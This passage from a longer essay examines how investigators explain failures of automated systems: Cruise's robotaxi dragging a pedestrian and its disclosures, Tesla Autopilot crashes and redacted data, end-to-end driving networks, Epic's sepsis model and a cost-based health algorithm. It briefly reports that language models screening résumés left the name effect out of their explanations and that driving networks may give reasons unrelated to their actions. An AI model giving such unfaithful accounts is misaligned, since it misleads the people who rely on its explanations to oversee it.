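The car stopped because one rear wheel was turning at a different rate from the others, which the software treated as a fault requiring an immediate stop, and not because it had recognised a person. Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, reportedly told colleagues that the car could otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet while it looked for somewhere to pull over. A side camera had the woman's feet and lower legs in view the whole time, but the software detected them only briefly and did not track them.

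The software's uncertain classification of the woman did not matter to the dragging, because after a collision Cruise's software treated anything that was not a vehicle as it would treat a pedestrian. It needed to detect where she was. If it could not, a rule that kept the car still whenever it lost track of someone it had just hit might have protected her. Exponent notes that an attentive human driver would have known they had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

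Cruise redacted much of Exponent's report as confidential business information, including details of how the software detected collisions and chose its response. As a result, outsiders can follow the main sequence of causes but cannot check every step.

### What Cruise told regulators

The robotaxi's records also allowed people to judge whether Cruise was open about the crash. The issue here is deliberate opacity about an event, because saying that the car had dragged someone did not require understanding a neural network.

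A Cruise engineer worked out from the car's data that it had probably moved with the woman underneath, and told colleagues at 3:45 a.m. the next day. Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 employees had received this information before the company briefed officials later that day. In notes for the briefing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, Cruise's deputy general counsel called the movement the "biggest issue candidly".

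Cruise nevertheless decided not to raise the dragging unless someone asked. Staff planned to play a 45-second video of the crash and answer questions. In the NHTSA meeting, the connection kept failing and regulators did not see the whole video. Cruise sent them a copy that afternoon. The rules required "post-crash details", but Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. A paralegal prepared both, and the second claimed there were no updates. Cruise added the information in November, after GM urged it to.

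The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issued Cruise's driverless permits, says the video it saw ended when the car first stopped. Most Cruise employees in the meeting remembered playing the full version. Cruise could reconstruct its car's movements to a hundredth of a second, but an examination of the presenter's computer could not establish which version the DMV had seen.

San Francisco's transport, police and fire officials saw the video without interruptions that afternoon. They noticed the second movement and asked whether the car had moved with the woman underneath it, and Cruise confirmed that it had. The video was clear enough when it played properly, but regulators should not have to watch closely to learn the most serious fact about a crash.

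Cruise gave journalists worse information. It showed them a video that ended at the moment of impact and told them the car had stopped immediately. Its communications staff kept repeating this claim after senior leaders knew it was false. They were preoccupied with correcting early reports that blamed the robotaxi for the first collision. *Forbes* reported the dragging on October 6, after a local politician mentioned it.

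Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but said the evidence did not establish that anyone had intended to mislead regulators. That conclusion deserves some caution because Quinn Emanuel did not interview the regulators, and some employees said people at the company were relieved that the DMV had not noticed the dragging. In *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) adds that the firm's clients included GM and that its report does not cover GM's internal discussions.

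### The penalties

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, 2023, accusing the company of withholding the second movement. Cruise then stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled the software in 950 cars. Its chief executive resigned, and by mid-December the company had dismissed nine executives and laid off 24 percent of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

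The fines were small by comparison. Cruise offered the CPUC $75,000 in January 2024, and the commission approved a penalty of $112,500 that June. In September Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over its incomplete reports. In a November agreement with the Justice Department, it admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and accepted a $500,000 criminal fine. The admission went well beyond Quinn Emanuel's findings. GM announced in December 2024 that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi business.

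The crash itself might have led only to a recall. Quinn Emanuel called the suspension a "self-inflicted wound", which seems right, since the DMV complained mainly about what Cruise had failed to disclose.

### What changes when one network drives

Investigators could explain both crashes because the driving systems were modular. Each component passed its result to the next, and the cars recorded many of those results. In Tempe, the log contained the labels, predicted paths and planned movements, so the NTSB could see where the error started and how it spread. Some components were neural networks, including the one Cruise's software used to predict how road users would move. Its predictions went to a separate planner, so Exponent could compare them with what happened.

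Many newer systems train one large network end to end. In the simplest version, the network takes in camera images and puts out steering and braking commands:

(steering, braking) = *f*(images)

Nothing in this formula corresponds to a label such as "bicycle" or to a predicted path. According to *VLAD* (2025), developers like the end-to-end approach mainly because errors in a modular system can accumulate as they pass from one component to the next, as happened in the Tempe crash. An end-to-end network does not have to label a pedestrian, so it has no rule for discarding her history when her label changes.

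If such a car had hit Herzberg, its log could still contain the images, the speed and the commands. Investigators could establish that the car did not brake and when she came into view, which in the Uber car's video was only about two seconds before impact. They could not point to the moment when the software mistook her for a vehicle, because it would have had no separate component for identifying objects.

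They could still run experiments if the company had kept the sensor data and the exact version of the network. They could edit the bicycle out of the images, brighten the scene or move Herzberg to a crosswalk, then rerun the network to see whether the car would brake. This is like changing the name on a résumé to test for hiring bias. If the car would brake for Herzberg without the bicycle but not with it, the bicycle contributed to the failure. The edits must look realistic, or the network may respond to flaws in them.

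In some end-to-end systems, the network also learns to draw a map or predict other road users' paths, which gives investigators more evidence to examine. But it is hard to know whether the driving commands depended on those outputs. A network could correctly mark a pedestrian on its map and still fail to brake for her.

### Explanations of end-to-end driving

Developers often add saliency maps, the highlighted images that Rudin criticised. *Vision-Language Cross-Attention for Real-Time Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a test in which researchers replaced a network's learned numbers with random ones. Many of the maps did not change, so they could not have shown what the network had learned. Other researchers found maps that highlighted road edges the driving system had never used. After a crash, a map like this could mislead an investigator about the cause.

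The paper proposes having the network produce its driving action and a verbal reason in the same pass, and argues that this eliminates mismatches between the two. That seems too optimistic, because the network could still brake for one reason and give another, much as the language models that screened résumés left the effect of the applicant's name out of their explanations. Producing both at once does prevent the explanation from describing an outdated version of the software.

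*An End-to-End Decision-Aware Multi-Scale Attention-Based Model for Explainable Autonomous Driving* (2026) also trains a model to learn decisions and reasons together. It suggests using the explanations to choose between models, since one with slightly lower accuracy but more sensible reasons may drive better in the real world. The pneumonia networks show why this could be valuable, but it works only if the stated reasons are the ones behind the model's decisions.

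Researchers do not always measure whether an explanation is faithful to the real reason for a car's action. In *DriveBLIP2*, Ling, Wan and colleagues (2025) built a system that highlights important objects in a driving video and then describes them. They report better scores than earlier systems on four standard measures, including BLEU, which counts how many words and phrases a text shares with a reference text. These scores measure how closely an explanation resembles a good one, so an unfaithful explanation can still score well. If the reference says "the car slows because a pedestrian is crossing", a system that gives the same sentence gets a perfect score, even if the car actually slowed because of the brake lights ahead.

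*Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a harder test. The researchers showed a language model four driving scenes, asked it to explain them, and then asked follow-up questions, such as what would have happened if something had been different. They argue that an explanation is faithful if the model also answers these questions correctly. This test could expose an improvised explanation, but a model can still give a consistent account that has nothing to do with its decision. The test also used a model that described videos, not one that drove a car.

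VLAD combines the two kinds of model. A language model chooses and explains a general manoeuvre, and an end-to-end driving network uses that choice. An investigator could, for example, read the system's explanation for turning left. That explanation would be less useful if the decision to turn was sensible but the network steered too close to a cyclist.

More direct methods examine the network's internal activity. *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) applies interpretability research to end-to-end driving models, and *What Do They See?* (2026) examines models that combine images, language and driving actions. Both cite work on sparse autoencoders, a technique that breaks this activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers then try to name each feature by looking at which images activate it.

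If investigators found a feature that responded to people pushing bicycles, they could check whether it was active in the seconds before a crash. They could also strengthen it and see whether the car would have braked. This second test would give better evidence than a saliency map because it changes the network's behaviour. Karvonen and Marks similarly changed a language model's behaviour by editing its representation of race. But the technique may not find a feature for every cause, and a feature that seems to represent pedestrians may also respond to something else.

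For now, investigators of a crash involving an end-to-end system would probably have a good record of what happened but be less certain why. The system would also be harder to fix. Uber could change the rule that discarded Herzberg's tracking history, whereas the developer of an end-to-end network would usually have to retrain it and hope that the change did not cause errors elsewhere. The developer could still replay the crash, as Uber did, to see whether the new version brakes.

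Developers can also keep some decisions outside the network. Whatever kind of system does the driving, they could add a simple rule that keeps the car still after it hits someone, and log each time the rule is applied. Such rules can be dangerous when they rely on wrong information, as Cruise's pull-over rule was, but engineers can at least read and test them before a crash.

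## Tesla Autopilot: who holds the evidence after a crash

Tesla's Autopilot needs a human driver to watch the road, whereas the Cruise robotaxi had nobody at the wheel. Autopilot combines Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which keeps a set speed but slows for vehicles ahead, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Engineers class this as Level 2 automation, in which the car steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver supervises and takes over when necessary. Full Self-Driving (FSD), a Tesla product that also works on city streets, is Level 2 too, despite its name.

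An Autopilot crash can be the fault of the software, the driver or both. The car's data is usually the best evidence for deciding which, and Tesla holds much of it.

### Why drivers stop watching

Supervising Autopilot is hard because it usually works. If a driver has to rescue the car at random, once every 10,000 miles on average, and drives 1,000 miles a month, the chance of going six months without a rescue is *e*⁻⁰·⁶, or about 55 percent. By then the driver has learned from experience that watching the road is unnecessary. The Uber operator in Tempe had a similar problem, although she was a trained, paid employee.

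Tesla's design made this worse. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) compares Autopilot with other carmakers' Level 2 systems. When a driver tried to adjust the steering by hand, Autopilot resisted and then Autosteer switched off. The other systems let the driver steer and resumed afterwards. A Tesla driver who kept losing Autosteer this way could easily learn not to adjust the steering. NHTSA also criticised the name "Autopilot", which suggests that the driver is not in control, while rivals use words such as "assist".

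Drivers could also lose track of which features were on. Turning the wheel might switch off Autosteer but leave the cruise control running, so the car kept its speed and drifted out of its lane. NHTSA examined 55 such crashes in detail, and in 43 of them the driver overrode the steering less than five seconds before the crash. These drivers needed to know that the car had stopped steering, which does not require understanding a neural network.

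### The Key Largo crash

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Naibel Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo were standing beside the SUV. Benavides died and Angulo was seriously injured. Her family and Angulo sued Tesla in *Benavides v. Tesla*.

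Tesla says McGee alone caused the crash because he was speeding with his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's cruise control. It also says no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the collision. This is a serious argument, since drivers sometimes need to accelerate when the software would not. If McGee's foot did stop the car from braking, the cause was a rule Tesla's engineers chose rather than an obscure calculation.

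The plaintiffs replied that Tesla had encouraged McGee to trust the car and let him use Autopilot on a road it was not designed for. McGee testified that he had expected the car to help if he made a mistake. The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Brett Schreiber, argued that even the name "Autopilot" showed Tesla was willing to mislead people, as Value The Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million* reports.

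These two accounts are compatible. McGee was reckless to look away at that speed, and he might have been less willing to do so in a car without Autopilot. The harm seems to have come more from a misunderstanding of what the product could do than from an unexplained decision by the software.

### The data Tesla said it did not have

After a serious crash, a Tesla can send the company a record that includes video and sensor data. The record can show whether Autopilot was on, what the car's cameras detected and when the driver pressed a pedal. The plaintiffs asked Tesla for the record from McGee's car, but the company said it did not have one.

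The plaintiffs' expert recovered the data from the car's Autopilot computer and found that the car had sent a copy to Tesla soon after the crash. Tesla then located the copy on its servers. The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding evidence. Tesla's lawyers said the company had handled the data badly but had not meant to conceal anything.

Even if Tesla is right, the company for years had the best record of a fatal crash while telling the victims' lawyers that it did not have it. Most people who lose a relative in a crash could not pay for a long lawsuit and a forensic expert, so they would have had to accept Tesla's answer.

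The missing record could have changed who paid for the crash, although it did not cause the crash. The problem was access to the record, not the complexity of the software, as it was when Cruise failed to tell regulators about the dragging.

### The verdict and the appeal

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible and McGee responsible for the rest. Tesla's share of the roughly $129 million in compensatory damages was $42.6 million, with $19.5 million going to Benavides' estate and $23.1 million to Angulo. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, bringing its total to about $243 million.

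Tesla asked Judge Beth Bloom to throw out the verdict. According to Electrek (2026), an electric-vehicle news site often critical of Tesla, the company argued that the jury should not have heard some of chief executive Elon Musk's public claims about Autopilot. Bloom refused in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supported" the verdict. Tesla had earlier rejected a $60 million settlement.

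Tesla has appealed to the federal appeals court in Atlanta, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the case as pending. The Chamber, a business lobby, supports Tesla and objects that the verdict would give carmakers a duty to adopt "non-standard automotive features". NHTSA's comparison with other carmakers weakens this objection, because the agency found that Tesla was an outlier in how weakly it kept drivers engaged. But NHTSA made that comparison after 2019, so it does not show what was standard when McGee crashed.

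The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the court to overturn the verdict or, failing that, to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, as Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports. If the court counts only the compensatory damages that Tesla owes, the punitive award would fall from $200 million to about $128 million.

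Tesla has confidentially settled other cases over Autopilot and FSD. Electrek interprets the settlements as a sign that Tesla fears juries, but settling might also be cheaper than going to trial. Evidence like the data from McGee's car is less likely to become public when a case settles.

### What NHTSA found in 956 crashes

NHTSA closed its investigation of Autopilot on April 25, 2024. It had reviewed 956 crashes in which someone initially alleged that Autopilot was in use, and classified them as follows.

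| NHTSA's classification | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 211 | 13 |
| Tesla lost grip, for example on a wet road | 145 | 0 |
| Driver accidentally switched off Autosteer | 111 | 0 |
| An early version of FSD was in use | 75 | 1 |
| Too little information to judge | 131 | 4 |
| Another vehicle was at fault | 165 | 4 |
| Unrelated to Autopilot, or Autopilot not fully on | 81 | 7 |
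| Other | 37 | 0 |

The 13 fatal crashes in the first row killed 14 people. Counting all 29 fatal crashes would overstate Autopilot's role, since NHTSA attributed some of them to other vehicles or found that Autopilot was not fully on. But 13 could be too low, because NHTSA could not classify four fatal crashes.

For 109 crashes in which the front of a Tesla hit a hazard, NHTSA could measure how long the hazard had been visible. In 59 of them, an attentive driver would have seen it at least five seconds before impact, and in 19 of those 59, at least ten seconds before. At 60 mph, a car covers 440 feet in five seconds. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes firmly, at 7 m/s², needs only about 300 feet to stop.

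Yet in 82 percent of the 135 crashes with suitable data, drivers did not brake or braked less than a second before impact. These drivers had passed Tesla's attention checks, which suggests that the checks were too weak.

NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) concludes that a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do led to "foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes". This wording puts some of the blame on drivers for misusing Autopilot and some on Tesla, which could have foreseen the misuse and designed the car to account for it.

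NHTSA could reach this conclusion without finding out why the software missed each obstacle. Any Level 2 system will miss some obstacles, which is why it needs a driver. However, the findings do not show that Autopilot causes more crashes than ordinary driving, in which people also get distracted.

Some evidence never reached NHTSA or Tesla. A car can report a crash to Tesla remotely only if it has a working antenna and a mobile signal, and it mostly does so only when the crash sets off an airbag or a similar device. NHTSA found Autopilot crashes that the cars had not reported to Tesla, so secrecy did not cause those gaps in the records.

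### Whether the recall worked

Tesla had already responded in December 2023 by recalling about 2 million cars for a software update. The update enlarged the warnings on some models, checked drivers' attention more strictly in certain situations and suspended Autopilot for a week after repeated inattention. It also offered a setting that turns off cruise control together with Autosteer, so that the car slows noticeably when it stops steering. By January 2026 nearly 99 percent of the recalled cars had the update, judging by NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

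NHTSA doubted that this was enough and opened a review of the recall on the day it closed the main investigation. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists its reasons. Updated cars had already been in 20 crashes of the same three types. In tests with the driver-facing camera covered, NHTSA could not detect any change in when the warnings began. The setting meant to prevent confusion about steering was off by default in cars already on the road, and a driver could change it while driving.

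The default setting is the clearest weakness, because drivers who do not realise that the steering can switch off separately have no reason to look for a fix in a menu. The 20 crashes are harder to interpret, because some updated cars would still have crashed even if the update had halved the crash rate. NHTSA therefore asked Tesla how many miles drivers had covered on Autopilot with and without the update, but it does not appear to have published a conclusion.

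### The investigations of Full Self-Driving

The most advanced FSD investigation began in October 2024, after four crashes in poor visibility, one of which killed a pedestrian. In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded it to an engineering analysis, the stage that often precedes a recall. By then it covered nine crashes and about 3.2 million cars, and Electrek reports that NHTSA was examining six more incidents.

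FSD relies on cameras, which glare, fog or dust can obscure. In the crashes that NHTSA (2026) reviewed, the system either did not detect that its cameras' view was poor or warned the driver only just before impact. It also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla has developed an update to detect poor visibility better, and NHTSA is examining how well it works and which cars can use it.

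The software's own failure matters more here than it did in Key Largo. Recent versions of FSD use an end-to-end network, so investigators may struggle to establish why the software missed a particular vehicle. Drivers supervising FSD have a simpler problem in that they cannot tell when the cameras' view is impaired unless the car warns them. Even an attentive driver could reasonably assume that the car is still tracking the vehicle ahead.

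A second investigation concerns 58 incidents in which cars using FSD allegedly broke traffic laws, for example by running red lights or entering the opposite lane. NHTSA often depends on Tesla for the facts. In this investigation, NHTSA (2026) agreed that Tesla would write a detailed account of an incident where the requested data did not exist.

NHTSA is also investigating whether Tesla reports crashes on time. Carmakers must report serious crashes involving driver assistance to the agency, but many of Tesla's reports arrived months late, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025). In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), Tesla asked the agency to keep the marked parts of its answer confidential.

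### The robotaxi service

In June 2025 Tesla began offering robotaxi rides in Austin, Texas, at first with a safety monitor in the car. When NHTSA asked about the service that July, Tesla requested that its reply be kept confidential, and the agency released no public version, as Bloomberg Government's *NHTSA Staff Sought Ride in Tesla Robotaxis in Austin Last Month* (2025) reports.

On September 3, 2026, Tesla started using the Cybercab, a robotaxi that passengers cannot take over because it has no steering wheel or pedals. The same day, NHTSA opened an inquiry into how Tesla had certified that the car meets federal safety standards, some of which Tesla may have considered inapplicable (NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026)).

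In October NHTSA began considering a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists four reported incidents and no crashes. The agency has not decided whether the allegation warrants a full investigation. The petitioner supplied three videos, so in this case outsiders could gather some evidence.

### What the redactions hide

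NHTSA publishes the crash reports it receives, but a company can ask it to black out confidential business information. According to Electrek, Tesla redacts the narrative, the written description of what happened, in 99.9 percent of its reports, while GM, Ford and Toyota redact almost none. Tesla also redacts the software version and whether the road was within the system's approved operating area. As a result, Electrek points out, outsiders cannot tell whether a driver was using Autopilot or FSD.

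On August 22, 2026, a Tesla crossed the median of a New Jersey highway and hit an SUV, killing the SUV's driver, Phillip Eastman. Police said the Tesla's driver had lost control, and no news report mentioned driver assistance. But *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) matched the crash to a redacted federal report in which Tesla had marked the driver-assistance system as "Verified Engaged". *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reports that the same project had identified three more fatal crashes by November.

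This does not establish that the software caused Eastman's death. Tesla must report a fatal crash if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before the crash, so the driver could have switched it off or overridden it before the car left the road. The narrative might show whether that happened. Without it, and if a journalist had not found the match, Eastman's family would have had little reason to ask Tesla for the car's data.

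Tesla argues that competitors could use the information to judge how well each version of its software works, and perhaps count the crashes linked to each one (Engadget's *Tesla is trying to stop certain self-driving crash data becoming public*). That is plausible, but safety researchers would want to make the same comparison. Outsiders would need the version numbers to notice if a new version led to more crashes of one type.

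*The Washington Post* sued NHTSA for the records. In March 2026 a federal judge ruled that the agency could withhold Tesla's narratives and software versions, as FOIA Advisor's *Court opinions* (2026) explains. The judge ruled this way partly because NHTSA had routinely granted Tesla's confidentiality requests, so the company could reasonably rely on confidentiality. The judge also found that NHTSA had not yet justified withholding the operating-area data or the crash locations, and had improperly redacted information from other manufacturers.

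The ruling concerns what the public can see. NHTSA receives the unredacted reports and can demand more data, so it can still find a dangerous pattern. But for 510 of the 956 Autopilot crashes, NHTSA relied mainly on Tesla's narratives, videos and logs, and outside researchers cannot check how it interpreted the narratives because they are not allowed to see them.

Tesla's robotaxi crash reports suggest that secrecy can also harm the company. Tesla redacted the narrative in every report until May 2026, when it released all 17. Electrek concluded from them that the automated system was not at fault in most of the crashes, though some were worrying. In at least two, a remote human operator was driving the car, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. Before the release, anyone counting the crashes could have blamed the software for those too.

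## Hospital prediction tools: missed sepsis and underestimated illness

A patient who gets worse because hospital software missed a warning sign may look like any other patient whose illness progressed. To find out whether the software works, researchers usually have to compare its predictions with what happened to thousands of patients. They have done this repeatedly for the Epic Sepsis Model, an alarm that hundreds of US hospitals have adopted.

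Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. It kills more than 350,000 people in the United States every year, according to STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn't predict victory*. Early antibiotics and fluids save lives, but early sepsis is hard to recognise. More than half of US hospitals use record-keeping software from Epic Systems, which built a model that rechecks each patient's record every 15 to 20 minutes and scores their risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. Staff get an alert when the score reaches a threshold the hospital chooses.

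### The Michigan test

Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published the first independent test of the model in 2021. They used the records of 27,697 patients who stayed at the university's hospital in 2018 and 2019. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* gives the main result, an AUC of 0.63, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

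The hospital's threshold was a score of 6, which divided the 38,455 hospital stays as follows.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |

Epic's sepsis prediction model missed 67 percent of the sepsis cases while raising an alert in 18 percent of all hospital stays. Only 12 percent of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so even staff who responded only to each patient's first alert would have had to check about eight patients to find one case. If staff had rechecked patients at every alert for sepsis that would begin within four hours, they would have had to evaluate 109 to find one case, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

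Epic replied that Michigan had set a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to check many patients, and had not tuned the model first (Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*). A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but missed more cases. It would not have changed the AUC, which measures how well the model ranks patients regardless of the threshold.

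Epic also pointed to 183 patients the model flagged who did not get antibiotics in time, so staff might otherwise have missed them. This is a real benefit if staff act on the alerts, but the model issued about 38 alerts for each of these patients. It also failed to flag about 680 other patients who got antibiotics late, so it caught only about a fifth of the patients who most needed an alert.

Epic said the model was not secret because administrators at its customers' hospitals could see the full formula and inputs. The first version was a readable logistic regression, so it was opaque mainly to patients and outside researchers. But a hospital could not tell from the formula how often the model would be wrong about its own patients.

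### An alarm that followed the doctors

Singh attributes the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's to what the model learned to predict. Epic identified sepsis cases from billing codes and dated each one from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict whether and when clinicians would recognise sepsis, although an alarm is most useful for the cases they miss.

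Its inputs also included antibiotics. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics at 2:00 p.m. The order raises the patient's score at 2:15, and the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis at 5:00. The model would be credited with predicting sepsis almost three hours early, even though it alerted the doctor to something she already suspected. The pneumonia model's asthma error arose in a similar way.

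Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much the timing of predictions mattered. Across 77,582 stays at Michigan's hospital, they counted only the predictions made before certain points.

| Predictions counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
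| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before staff began testing or treating for it | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An AUC of 0.47 is slightly worse than guessing. Some of the drop may be because a patient's record contains less information early in the stay. Even so, the model was of little use when a warning could have helped most.

Reading the formula might have helped, because a doctor who saw antibiotics among the inputs could have asked whether the model was predicting sepsis or detecting that someone had begun to treat it. To answer that, the doctor would still have needed to know when the antibiotics were ordered and when the alerts fired.

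The Epic sepsis model also performed poorly outside Michigan. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) tested the first version in two county emergency departments, where it flagged 14.7 percent of sepsis cases.

### The second version

Epic released a new model in 2022 that used a more widely accepted definition of sepsis. According to STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*, the company also began recommending that each hospital train the model on its own data before using it. The new model replaced logistic regression with gradient-boosted trees, which add up the results of many small decision trees and are much harder to interpret.

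The new version predicts sepsis better than the old one. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) compared the two on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 for the new model and from 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. The new model's AUC stayed between 0.80 and 0.90 when they counted only predictions made before staff had shown signs of suspecting sepsis.

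Epic changed the definition of sepsis and the training data at the same time as the type of model, so nobody can tell from these results how much the added complexity helped. The results therefore don't clearly count against Rudin's case for readable models.

False alarms remain common. With the threshold set to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, only 13 to 26 percent of flagged patients had sepsis. Catching 60 percent required a threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many cases or overwhelm its staff with alerts.

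The definition of sepsis also affects the results. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the new model silently at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital group, so its scores could not influence treatment. The same 198,494 visits included 5,832 cases of sepsis under one standard definition and 2,366 under another. The AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 across three definitions. Under the definition used to train the model, the AUC was 0.89, but it was 0.75 for predictions made before staff first ordered a lactate test, a common step when they suspect sepsis. The new model may therefore still depend partly on what clinicians have already noticed.

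Results also look better when researchers judge the model once per stay, by its highest score, than when they judge every prediction. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* found an AUC of 0.86 per stay and 0.62 per prediction. The per-prediction figure is more relevant to a nurse deciding whether to act on a particular alert.

By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, according to Epic. More than 100 health care organisations, many of which run several hospitals, still used the original.

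### Whether the alarm injured anyone

These studies show that the first version performed poorly, but not that it injured any patients. If the model fails to flag someone with sepsis, that person is no worse off than in a hospital without the model, unless staff take the lack of an alert as reassurance. At Michigan, about 60 percent of the patients the model missed got antibiotics in time anyway.

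False alarms could do harm by taking staff away from other patients or leading them to ignore alerts. According to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, after nurses said there were too many. This shows that the alerts burdened staff, but not that any patient's treatment suffered.

The evidence that the model saved lives is also thin. Epic cites a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina, in which use of the model was associated with a 4 percent reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. Death rates can fall for other reasons, such as better training introduced alongside the software. Wong and colleagues did not study the new version's effect on deaths. A convincing test would be to turn on the alerts in randomly chosen wards and compare death rates there with those in the other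 wards.

The lack of documented injuries also does not show that the model was safe. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* points out that no central reporting is required when a patient gets poor care because of faulty AI. A family whose relative died of sepsis would have little reason to suspect that the model had failed to raise an alarm.

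### Predicting cost in place of illness

The link between racial bias and physical harm is more direct in the commercial software that US health systems use to choose patients with complex needs for extra help. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one such algorithm, of a type that affects millions of patients. They found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score.

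The algorithm underestimated how ill Black patients were because it used the predicted cost of a patient's care as a proxy for illness. Sicker people generally cost more to treat, but Black patients had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them than on equally ill white patients.

Suppose white patients cost $2,000 a year for each chronic illness and Black patients cost $1,500, and the programme accepts anyone with a predicted cost of at least $8,000. A white patient qualifies with four illnesses, but a Black patient needs six, because five would cost only $7,500. The algorithm could produce this result without using race, even if its cost predictions were perfectly accurate.

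Removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. With the same number of places, about 2.6 times as many Black patients would get help. The study measured who would be selected, not how many people became sicker without the help. But the people passed over were seriously ill, and some had uncontrolled conditions.

Obermeyer and colleagues could trace the cause of the bias because they had the algorithm's inputs, its target, its scores and the patients' later health and costs. With only scores and race, they might have seen that the software selected fewer Black patients, but not whether Black patients were healthier. They found the bias by comparing the scores with illness. If they had checked the scores only against costs, the software would have seemed to work well.

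Disclosing the model's target could have alerted a hospital to the danger without an explanation of its calculations. This supports Cofone and Strandburg's case for disclosing a system's objective. As in hiring and lending, a faithful explanation to one patient, such as "your predicted costs are too low", would not have revealed the gap between groups.

### Doctors given biased advice

Doctors can overrule a bad prediction if they recognise it, so US regulators have encouraged developers to show the logic behind medical AI. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a randomised experiment, published in 2023, in which Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations help.

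Researchers recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The participants read descriptions of real patients with respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Each participant diagnosed two cases without AI and six with it. In three of the six, the advice came from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over.

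Half of the participants also saw a saliency map of the X-ray, which the researchers call a heatmap. Without AI, clinicians were right 73.0 percent of the time. The table shows how much the AI's advice changed their accuracy, in percentage points.

| AI advice | Without heatmap | With heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps recovered about 2 of the 11 points of accuracy lost to the biased advice, a difference that could be due to chance. The margin of error runs from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so a modest benefit is possible. But even a gain of 7.2 points would leave clinicians less accurate than they were without AI.

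For patients over 80, the heatmaps highlighted areas of low bone density, which have nothing to do with pneumonia. To spot the problem, a clinician had to realise that the model was inferring age from bone density, then conclude that its diagnosis was unreliable. The problem in the readable pneumonia model was easier to spot because the suspicious graph was labelled "asthma".

### Newer systems and longer explanations

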